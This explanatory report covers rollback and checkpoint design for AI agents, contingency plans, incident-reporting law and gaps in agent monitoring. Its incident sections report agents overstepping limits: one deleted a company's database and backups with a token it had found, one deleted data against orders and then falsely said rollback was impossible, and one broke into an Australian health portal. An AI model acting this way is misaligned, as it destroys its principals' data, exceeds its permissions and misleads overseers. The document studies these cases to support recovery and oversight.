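An idempotency key prevents a second payment only if the program sends the same key both times, as ordinary software does. An agent restored from a checkpoint writes a new request, and if the model also generates the key, the new key will probably be different.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to transfer $500 to Bob. The agent creates a reference number and the bank makes the payment. Another service then returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it sends the request again with a new reference number. Bob receives $1,000, and the bank's records show two normal payments.

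Zheng, Yang and colleagues tested this with Claude Code, an open model and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. Because they designed the test to expose the problem, it doesn't show how often duplicate payments happen in live use. They treat the problem as an attack by someone in Bob's position, but an accidental crash would have the same effect.

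A survey of 12 agent frameworks found reports of unwanted or repeated side effects for every one, at least 45 reports in total. Users of CrewAI reported that it re-sent emails, and users of n8n reported repeated charges. Google warns in the documentation for its agent framework that rewinding a session doesn't undo effects on outside systems. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

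The shop can prevent most duplicate refunds by having its gateway create the key from the order number and a refund number. The first refund on order 88102 always gets the key refund-88102-1, however the agent words its request. If the restored agent requests $55 instead of $60, the payment service may reject the request because the amount no longer matches the key, and a person can look at the order. For a genuine second refund, a person would have to open refund number 2. The gateway must keep these numbers outside the agent's checkpoint. It should check its own log before each payment, since some services discard old keys after a day or so.

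ACRFence is a proposal for tools that lack such a convenient identifier. A program between the agent and its tools records every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with that record, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, with only the reference number or time changed, the program returns the earlier result and doesn't carry out the call.
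- If the purpose is different, such as a payment to someone else, the program blocks the call and shows the agent the earlier record. The agent can proceed only by explicitly starting a new branch of the task.
- If the call would reuse a permission that the agent has already spent, the program informs the agent before it makes the call.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues have not built or tested this remedy. The second model could mistakenly block a legitimate payment or allow a duplicate.

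Restoring a checkpoint can also let an agent reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves one refund of $600, the agent pays it, and the harness then restores a checkpoint saved just after the approval. The agent still has the approval but no record of having used it, and may apply it to another order. In two tests of this kind, a service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted the reused approval both times, while a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

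Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, argue that even a complete list of calls and approvals can't prevent this unless it also shows which calls refer to the same action. Otherwise, the system can't determine whether "approve purchase 42" repeats an approval it already has or requests a new one. They developed a program that finds every safe way to continue after a restore or proves that none exists, and they support their work with mathematical proofs and software tests. The program needs a formal description of the task and its rules, which few deployers are likely to have.

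### Systems that undo their own changes

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a group of agents that repair faults in cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and calculates how serious the problem is:

severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service guarantees + w₃ × lost capacity

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system recalculates the severity. If the severity is no higher than before, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the service has crashed, another agent undoes the commands in reverse order. For example, if a repair takes the severity from 15 to 22 and then down to 11, the changes stay. If the repair ends at 30, the other agent undoes them and the severity returns to 15.

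STRATUS rejects any command it can't undo, or replaces it with a reversible one. When an agent tries to delete a file, for instance, STRATUS moves the file to a backup disk instead.

Chen and colleagues tested three versions of STRATUS on 13 simulated cloud faults. The version limited to one attempt fixed two. A version that could retry, but only from whatever state the last attempt had left, fixed three. The full version, which undid each failed attempt before retrying, fixed nine. The sample is small, but this is good evidence that failed repairs get in the way of later ones. The full version took about 13 and a half minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for the single-attempt version.

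On a second set of 18 problems, STRATUS fixed nine. It fixed eight of them by restarting the faulty components, which worked because the simulated faults didn't survive a restart. Chen and colleagues point out that this may not work in real systems, where a wrong setting would still be there afterwards.

STRATUS also assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that every undo is perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is hard when other services are involved. STRATUS's measure of severity would miss Fault A, because unjustified refunds cause no alerts, break no service guarantees and use up no capacity.

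*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines checkpoints with compensating actions. To save a state, Planarian pauses the agent's programs, copies their files and memory, and records how many calls the agent has made to outside services. To return to that state, it stops the programs and runs a compensating action for each call made since the save, starting with the most recent. It then restores the files and memory.

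For each database change, Planarian saves the affected rows beforehand and records their identifiers afterwards, in the same transaction as the change, so that either everything happens or nothing does. To undo the change, it restores the rows that the agent altered or deleted and removes those the agent added. It rejects any request for which it has no compensating action.

Guo and colleagues report that Planarian improves task quality by up to 15 times with an overhead of 3%, but these figures come from different experiments. The 15-fold gain was in the score of a Mario game, where an agent could return to an earlier point after losing. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the score was 1.4 times as high. Part of the gain may come from the pauses needed to save each state, since a version that saved states but never went back to them also scored higher than the version without Planarian.

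The 3% is the extra time Planarian added across 50 database tasks. Guo and colleagues recorded an agent's requests and replayed them with and without Planarian, so the experiment doesn't show whether undoing actions helps an agent recover from real mistakes. The overhead was low partly because Planarian can save states while the agent waits for its model's output.

So far, Planarian can undo outside changes only in databases, and it assumes nobody else is changing the same data. A shop's order database doesn't meet that condition. Suppose the agent changes an address from Oak Street to Elm Street, and the customer then corrects it to Ash Street. Restoring the row Planarian saved would bring back Oak Street. The revision number in the shop's log guards against this.

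Research on keeping and using information is still far ahead of research on undoing its effects. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that carry information from one session to the next, and describes rollback as "the rarest capability". Ding and colleagues don't claim the survey is exhaustive, and they use a demanding standard of recovery, which covers information derived from a bad record and decisions based on it. For the refund agent, that would include a sales report that counts the 38 refunds as defective kettles, or a note that a customer is entitled to late returns.

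### Delaying actions that are hard to reverse

The easiest way to undo an action is to cancel it before it takes effect. The shop could have its gateway hold refunds in a queue for 24 hours before sending them to the payment company. At a steady refund rate, monitoring has a 90% chance of detecting Fault A within 18 hours, which leaves six hours to act before the first bad refund goes out. If staff stop the fault after nine hours, all 188 refunds are still in the queue. Staff can then cancel the bad ones and release the rest without asking any customer to return money.

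The delay makes customers wait an extra day, though card refunds often take several days to arrive anyway. The agent's email must say that the refund is awaiting confirmation, because otherwise cancelling it would break a promise. The same queue can hold every action the agent proposes in a run until a person or a rule approves the whole list. This is harder when a later step needs the result of an earlier one, such as a confirmation number. Guo and colleagues note that holding actions back lets a system cancel them before release but can't undo any it has already released.

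Deletion can work in a similar way. When the agent deletes a record, the gateway hides it but keeps the data. A separate program, using a password that the agent doesn't have, removes the data after 30 days. Until then, restoring the record takes one command. The shop pays for the extra storage and needs a faster way to erase customers' data when they ask.

### Two deleted databases

A delay of this kind could have helped PocketOS, a car-rental software company that lost its database in nine seconds in April 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 made a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The call deleted the live database and all the volume-level backups (a volume is a virtual disk).

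The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume, which held both the live data and the recent backups. The agent used an access token it had found, and PocketOS hadn't realised that the token allowed deletions. The Verge warns that some of these details come from the agent's own account. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* adds that PocketOS let the agent work on live systems instead of in a test environment.

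Reports differ on how much PocketOS lost. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports the loss of months of customer data, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* adds that the outage lasted 30 hours. According to The Verge, the data was eventually recovered. The reports may differ because of timing, since Crane published his account the day after the deletion. If the data was recovered, PocketOS was fortunate that a copy survived the agent's call, because its own recent backups were on the volume it was trying to recover.

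Any one of several measures would have reduced the damage. The call would have failed if the token had lacked permission to delete volumes. A waiting period before the final deletion would have made the deletion easy to cancel. Backups with another provider, or under an account the agent couldn't reach, would have survived. A command to undo the agent's last action could have worked only if one of these copies still existed.

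In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a software development platform, when the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. It then told him that rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

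If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data or overwritten it by starting to rebuild the database. An operator should check the provider's documentation and ask its support staff what can be recovered, then try a restore on a separate copy before changing anything else.

### What a rollback system requires

For the refund agent, a workable system would need the following:

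- A reversibility class for every tool, with the moment when it changes, such as when the parcel leaves the warehouse.
- The earlier value and revision number of every record, saved before the agent changes it.
- A compensation for each action that the shop can't restore, with its own idempotency key, and a log that gives the order in which to run them.
- Idempotency keys that the gateway creates from facts such as the order number, so that the model never chooses them.
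- A list of completed payments and used approvals that stays up to date when the agent returns to a checkpoint.
- Checkpoints that keep the agent's files, conversation and memory in step, and that identify every outside action taken since.
- A waiting period for deletions and large payments that is longer than the shop normally takes to detect a fault and respond.
- Backups under a separate account, preferably with another company, that none of the agent's passwords can delete.
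- A way to restore single records, so that repairing 38 refunds doesn't erase a morning's orders.
- A measured recovery time, taken from a restore that staff have actually carried out.

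## Writing and rehearsing the contingency plan

A contingency plan records decisions that staff would otherwise have to make during an incident, with little time and incomplete information. NIST's current guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), recommends building incident response into all of an organisation's operations. It follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Most of the work under the first three comes before any alert. The guidance is about cyberattacks, but a shop whose agent issues wrong refunds also needs to know who decides, what evidence to keep and how to recover.

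### What to settle beforehand

For each hour of the week, the plan should name a person with the authority to stop the agent, and a deputy. If each answers an alert within ten minutes 90% of the time, and their missed alerts are independent, at least one will answer within ten minutes 99% of the time. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* calls for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervening and a route for escalating cases, rather than the organisation chart that companies often present as proof of oversight.

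Each severity level needs a trigger that someone can check, because two people can argue for an hour about whether a fault is "major". For the refund agent, the levels might be:

| Level | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One confirmed change to the wrong customer's account, or more than $3,000 of refunds in an hour | The on-call engineer blocks the tool within ten minutes, at any hour |
| 2 | More than 459 refunds in a day, or a cumulative sum above 100 | The on-call engineer requires approval for refunds within 30 minutes, at any hour |
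| 3 | Run length or cost outside its control limits | An engineer investigates on the next working day |

The longest tolerable outage, which engineers call the recovery time objective, depends on the task. A customer can wait two days for a decision on a refund, but an address change must be made before the parcel leaves at 5 p.m. In its guidance for agents, AWS considers setting a separate objective for each kind of failure a sign of a mature operation.

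The recovery point objective is the longest period of data loss that the shop can tolerate. If the shop backs up its database only at midnight, a failure at 11 p.m. loses 23 hours of orders. If it can re-enter no more than 15 minutes of orders, it has to copy the database's own change log elsewhere at least every 15 minutes.

Someone other than the engineer who contains the fault should preserve the evidence. This person suspends automatic deletion, copies the affected records, saves the faulty release and asks the provider to keep its logs. Another person writes to customers using messages drafted in advance, because one written in a hurry may promise a refund that the shop later refuses.

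The plan also needs telephone numbers for the provider, the payment company and the company that hosts the data. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reports that PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, but that the incident ended well thanks to its cloud provider. AWS warns that contact lists go out of date and that some companies store emergency procedures on the same systems that have failed. The shop should keep a printed copy of the plan and call every number on it once a quarter.

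### How much work the fallback can absorb

At six minutes per case, 10,000 cases a day take 1,000 staff hours. That requires 125 people working eight hours each without a break, and an organization that uses an agent is unlikely to have that many staff.

The workload depends on how much of the agent the shop switches off. Suppose the 10,000 daily requests include 800 for refunds, 500 for address changes, 6,700 questions about where an order is and 2,000 other questions. At $30 an hour, the milder containment options are far cheaper:

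| Containment | Work left for staff | Hours a day | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require approval for refunds | Check about 500 proposed refunds at five minutes each | 42 | $1,250 |
| Remove the refund tool | Handle 800 refund requests | 80 | $2,400 |
| Make the agent read-only | Handle 1,300 refund and address requests | 130 | $3,900 |
| Switch the agent off | Handle everything | 1,000 | $30,000 |

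Fault A costs the shop $6,000 a day, and replacing the whole agent with staff would cost five times as much.

Some failures, such as an outage at the model's provider, force the shop to work without the agent. Suppose the shop can call on 20 people for seven hours each. In those 140 hours, they can handle 1,400 cases. Address changes should come first because of the parcel deadline, followed by refund requests. Together they take 130 hours, which leaves time for 100 other questions. Customers can check where their order is on a tracking page that doesn't use a language model.

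If the page satisfies 90% of those customers, 670 of their questions remain, along with 1,900 of the others. The backlog therefore grows by 2,570 cases a day. After three days, the whole team would need five and a half days to clear it, even if no new requests arrived. The plan should say that these cases wait, and an automatic reply should tell customers how long the wait will be.

The fallback also has to keep running during the restart. If the agent restarts with 10% of requests, the other 9,000 a day still need an answer. The shop can reduce this load by giving every customer a read-only agent and restoring the refund and address tools for only a tenth of them. Staff then handle 1,170 cases by hand, which takes 117 hours, within their capacity.

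### A one-page plan for Fault A

The shop writes this plan before the fault occurs, so it can't name the faulty version of the instructions. Instead, the plan refers to the last release with a normal refund count.

| When | Who | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Monitor | Call the on-call engineer when refunds pass 459 in a day or the cumulative sum passes 100 |
| Within 10 minutes | On-call engineer | Acknowledge the alert. If nobody does, the monitor calls the deputy |
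| Within 30 minutes | On-call engineer | Require approval for every refund unless the alert is clearly false. Leave the rest of the agent running. Refunds proposed overnight wait until 8 a.m. |
| Within 1 hour | Log keeper | Suspend log deletion. Save the current release and all refund records since the last normal day |
| Within 3 working hours | Refund reviewer | Check 20 random refunds against the refund policy. If all are justified, look for a bad product or a delivery problem |
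| Same day | On-call engineer | Compare refund counts by version of the instructions, tool and model. Restore the last release with a normal count and block the faulty one |
| Same day | Support manager | Tell customers with waiting refunds when to expect an answer. Ask nobody to return money yet |
| Within 5 days | Refund reviewer, then finance manager | The reviewer confirms each unjustified refund. The finance manager decides whether to reclaim the money or write it off |
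| Restart | Operations manager | Replay known good and bad requests. Allow automatic refunds for 10% of customers. Require approval again if a daily sample of 20 contains two unjustified refunds |
| Within 2 weeks | Operations manager | Record how long the fault ran and who noticed it. Change the monitor or the tests, and repeat the drill |

If the alert comes at 3 a.m., the overnight rule will leave about 100 refunds waiting at 8 a.m. Checking them takes nearly nine hours, so the plan should call for two reviewers that morning. Fault B needs its own page, starting with steps to block the address tool and hold the affected parcels.

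### Rehearsing with injected faults

The easiest rehearsal is a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an invented incident. A two-hour exercise may reveal that two people each expect the other to preserve the log, but it can't test whether the stop flag works. AWS places tabletop exercises at the third of its five maturity levels and start-to-finish drills in a test environment at the fourth.

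Engineers can test the monitor for Fault A by copying a normal day's log and changing 100 refusals in the copy into refunds. If the monitor works, it calls the on-call engineer. In a fuller drill, engineers give a test copy of the agent a faulty instruction, connect it to a stand-in payment service and feed it stored requests. The staff taking part shouldn't know which fault the engineers planted, or they will skip the diagnosis.

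The drill should time each stage separately. Suppose the monitor's call takes two minutes to go out, the engineer answers nine minutes later, spends 17 minutes looking for the gateway password, and then sets a flag that takes effect two minutes later. The stop takes 30 minutes in total, more than half of it spent looking for the password. To test the flag, engineers can start 14 test runs, the number normally in progress, and check the gateway's log for any tool call made after the flag took effect.

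AWS also warns that companies test how each component recovers but never test several together. In the shop, an outage at the model's provider might send every request to staff, whose approval screen uses the same provider to summarise cases. Both parts could pass their own tests and still fail in the same outage. Chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures to see how a system copes, can reveal such dependencies.

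A few successful drills are weak evidence that staff can reliably stop the agent in time. If they succeed in three drills out of three, the upper 95% confidence limit on their failure rate is still 63%. Drills are useful mainly because they reveal specific defects. AWS notes that companies often file their reviews without changing anything, so each defect needs an owner, a due date and a retest in the next drill.

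### Restoring the backup before anyone needs it

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a whole season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a television competition. According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the newspaper's sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server.

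The agent's part in this is unconfirmed. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" rather than AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* adds that TV4's programme director did not entirely rule out AI involvement.

There is less doubt that the backup failed, since the programme director said so herself. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the season again, but Aftonbladet put the lost work at several hundred days. The premiere has moved from November 22 to 2027. A working backup would have prevented most of the lost work and delay, whether an agent or a person deleted the files.

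A message that the backup program has finished doesn't prove that anyone can restore the data. The shop should load the backup onto a separate server, count the orders, compare a sample of recent ones with the payment company's records and place a test order. It should also time the restore. Copying two terabytes at 200 megabytes a second takes 2.8 hours, not including the checks. If the shop can tolerate only two hours without its database, it needs a second copy that is already running. The shop still needs the backup, because the running copy will repeat any deletion made in the original.

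Unlike a drill with people, this test can run automatically every night. If 59 restores in a row succeed, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of restores would fail, as long as conditions stay the same. A person should still do the test by hand now and then, since the automated version may rely on a password that nobody can find during an incident.

### Keeping staff able to do the work

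The fallback calculation assumes that staff need six minutes a case. If they are out of practice and need nine, the same 140 hours cover only 933 cases, fewer than the 1,300 urgent ones.

The shop can keep staff in practice by sending a random 1% of requests to people every day. These 100 cases take ten hours, or half an hour for each of the 20 people. The shop also learns how long a case really takes and whether staff can still access the tools.

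The same cases give the shop a baseline that does not depend on the agent. Over a month, staff would handle 3,000 of them, enough to measure the proper refund rate to within about 0.7 percentage points. If they refund 4% and the agent refunds 5%, the shop can detect Fault A even if the bad instruction has been there since launch.

### Legal duties to keep logs and report incidents

The plan has to include any legal deadlines. The European Union's AI Act places its main logging and reporting duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I lists laws on products such as medical devices. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that screens job applicants normally would be.

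The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments, postponed some of these duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, three days after publication, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. *Article 113* of the amended Act sets the EU dates in this table, which also includes two American state laws:

| Law | Whom it binds | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
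| AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | December 2, 2027 (Annex III); August 2, 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months | The same dates |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Keep logs for at least six months; suspend risky systems; report serious incidents | The same dates |
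| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, and deployers that can't reach the provider | Report serious incidents within 15, 10 or 2 days | August 2, 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

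The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help to identify risks. Under activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, providers must keep whichever of these logs they control, and under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must do the same. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

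Six months would be a sensible time for the shop to keep its logs, even without a legal duty to do so. At 80,000 records a day and 5 kilobytes each, the logs would take up about 73 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. IAPP observes that companies often have a retention policy but can't show that it covers a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. A drill can include retrieving them.

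If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under draft guidance that the Commission published in September 2025, the provider's reporting duties pass to the deployer if the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*.

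A serious incident, as defined in SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, is one that leads directly or indirectly to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Fault A would be very unlikely to qualify, even if the agent were high-risk.

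The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a report as soon as the provider establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms many people). The first report may be incomplete.

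Providers must also inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A provider planning to roll back a version should therefore save the faulty release first, and inform the authorities before changing anything for the investigation.

Most of these reports go to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Under the Omnibus, as published on EUR-Lex, some go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The deadlines are the same for both.

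The Omnibus left Article 73's starting date unchanged, but it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Providers may therefore have little to report under Article 73 before December 2027.

The American laws bind the companies that develop the most powerful models, not the businesses that use them. SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, and one example is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has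 occurred.

The shop's most pressing deadline probably comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. If Fault B reveals an EU customer's details to a stranger, the shop may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it.

### Late notification in the Medicare portal case

All these deadlines begin only when somebody knows about the incident. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

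| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent retrieves public and non-public data from the portal | 0 |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
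| September 15 | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the incident | 92 |

The longest delay, up to 54 days, came before OpenAI had documented the breach. A reporting deadline would not have shortened it, but better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government might have. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted the investigation to examine why government systems had also missed the breach. Log retention matters too, because OpenAI's August review could not have found a breach from June if the company had deleted its logs after 30 days.

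OpenAI then took at least 29 more days to tell the agency. A 15-day limit would have required a report by August 27, and a 72-hour limit by August 15. None of the AI laws described above seems to have applied such a limit to this breach. The EU rules cover high-risk systems on the European market, the RAISE Act had not taken effect, and no published account suggests that the breach met California's narrow definition.

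The last nine days passed inside the Australian government. OpenAI had written to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, and nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. It described a "security vulnerability", which may have made it look like a routine tip, though it also explained that the model had read program files and created a test file on the server. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, but the agency needed time to check the report itself.

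The shop could face the same problem if its agent damaged a supplier's system. Its plan should require a first message, even an incomplete one, within 24 hours of the first credible sign of harm to an outsider. Someone should then phone the supplier and keep calling until a named person confirms that they have read the message.

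## Where monitoring falls short in practice

There is little independent evidence on how ordinary companies monitor their agents. Researchers have gathered experts' opinions and counted what developers publish, but most of the surveys come from firms that sell monitoring software.

### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues give the broadest account in their NIST report, which has the number AI 800-4. NIST held three online workshops in April and May 2025, for 33 federal staff, 26 invited outside specialists and 157 members of a larger consortium. Altogether they drew on about 200 outside experts, staff from more than ten agencies and 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the comments and excerpts into six kinds of monitoring, which would raise these questions for the refund agent:

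| Kind of monitoring | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the refund rate stay near 4%? |
| Operational | Do the model and the order database respond in time? |
| Human factors | Do customers understand that a refund still needs approval? |
| Security | Can an outsider trick the agent into paying? |
| Compliance | Does the shop keep its logs as long as the law requires? |
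| Large-scale impacts | Do wrong refusals fall mainly on one group of customers? |

Fault A belongs under functionality, so a shop could do well on the other five kinds of monitoring and still miss it. Practitioners were less concerned about what to measure for functionality than about how to measure it. They lacked baselines, thresholds for action and reliable correct answers to compare with the agent's work. Correct answers often arrive late or never. For instance, a customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to report it.

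Many participants wanted standards they could trust, and some didn't know whether anyone had assessed the commercial monitoring tools. Standards are hard to write partly because useful measures depend on the task; a refund rate, for example, doesn't help in judging a coding agent.

One participant said that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results. A refund rate of 4.4% instead of 4% could easily be chance after 1,000 runs but deserves a closer look after 10,000, so a dashboard should show the number of runs and a margin of error.

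Participants also said that long agent tasks are expensive to monitor and that people who understand them are hard to hire. One pointed out that vendors have no reason to build monitoring features if customers won't pay for them.

The lack of an agreed response to anomalies is the gap that matters most for recovery. A participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who was responsible for putting incidents right. OpenAI had this problem in June 2026, when staff investigated an alert about its agents and let the test continue.

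The report is good evidence that these gaps exist, but it relies on expert views, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each gap is. NIST invited people who already worked on monitoring, so companies that do none were probably underrepresented. The hosts took notes instead of recording the sessions, and the literature review stopped at June 2025, before several of the newer recording and recovery tools appeared.

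### What frameworks record and developers publish

In *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI finds that today's agent frameworks don't consistently generate the records companies need for monitoring. The survey by Wang and colleagues similarly found that fewer systems recorded permissions and reasoning than inputs and results. Deployers therefore can't assume that a popular framework's default log will support an investigation.

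OpenTelemetry's *AI Agent Observability* describes work on a common convention for frameworks such as CrewAI, AutoGen and LangGraph. Each framework could still add its own fields, so a shared monitor might not be able to check approvals in every framework.

Public documents give even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) collects information on 30 widely used agents in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Developers have published formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself for only four of the 30, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. This count measures disclosure, and a developer may monitor its agent carefully without publishing anything. But a customer choosing between agents can't distinguish that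 developer from one that does no monitoring.

### What surveys of practitioners add

The academic study *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) combines 20 case studies with a 47-question online survey of people who build agents. The survey ran from July to October 2025. The main results cover 86 systems in production or pilot use, some with more than a million users.

Stein's *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which cites the survey, reports that 68% of deployers restrict their agents, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. A step limit is a simple way to reduce damage when monitoring is weak, but the kettle run fits within ten steps, so the limit would stop neither Fault A nor Fault B.

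The survey's respondents were recruited through agent-building events, an online course and professional networks, and they could skip any question. Even a random sample of 86 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and these respondents were probably more interested in agents than most.

The larger surveys come from vendors. Splunk, a Cisco company that sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026). Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) covers 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. LangChain, which makes an agent framework, surveyed more than 1,300 practitioners, according to the blog post *Everyone bought AI observability nobody owns agent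 behavior*.

| Vendor | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Teams with agents in production that have some form of observability | 94% |
| Splunk | Respondents who say they can reliably catch invented answers | 58% |
| Monte Carlo | Builders who say they can easily trace a failure from end to end | 47% |
| Splunk | Respondents whose organisation hasn't decided who owns a misbehaving agent | 38% |
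| Monte Carlo | Respondents who can't disable or roll back a failing agent within minutes | 36% |

The vendors asked different people different questions, so these figures don't show a decline from one stage to the next. A team that records only timings and errors can count itself among the 94%, but those records would not be enough to trace a bad refund. Monte Carlo doesn't make clear whether the 36% refers to all respondents, only the builders, or only the builders who deployed quickly.

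All these answers are also self-reports. A team that says it can catch invented answers may never have tested this by planting some. In Monte Carlo's survey, 82% of senior leaders said they had clear authority to intervene, but half of the same group had discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. About 52% of builders said they learned of problems through customer complaints, which would rarely reveal Fault A.

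Monte Carlo also reports that 62% of leaders but 52% of builders said their organisation had automated rollbacks or kill switches for agents. If the 95 respondents who weren't builders were all leaders, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The difference may be real, but the sample is too small to show that it is.

There is better evidence of confusion over ownership. Besides the 38% in the table, 42% of Splunk's respondents said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for observing AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*. Help Net Security gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers may see a performance fault while the security team sees an attack, and each team may start its own investigation.

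Splunk also found that 57% of organisations spent more on observability than on the infrastructure it monitored. That figure seems to include monitoring of ordinary software, so it doesn't isolate the cost of monitoring agents. Splunk has a commercial interest in the subject, but a finding that monitoring is expensive is unlikely to increase its sales.

### How much agents use tools that act

Monitoring matters more as agents go beyond reading and writing text. Srikumar and Nguyen write that the share of "action" tools, which agents use to edit files, run code or make payments, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The figure comes from Stein's study, where it has a narrower meaning.

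Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, small programs that offer tools to agents. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something outside the agent. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time.

Action tools account for 65% of estimated use but only 36% of published tools. Stein estimates use from software downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers, or about a fifth, and which count installations, not tool calls. A team that sets up a fresh test machine every night could add 30 downloads a month even if its agent never changed anything, while a server that runs on its owner's computers could handle thousands of calls a day and add no downloads. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out.

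The direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size, because Stein used the same method throughout. But a few popular packages could account for much of the change, and 90% of the downloads were for software-related servers. The figures are therefore weak evidence about refund agents.

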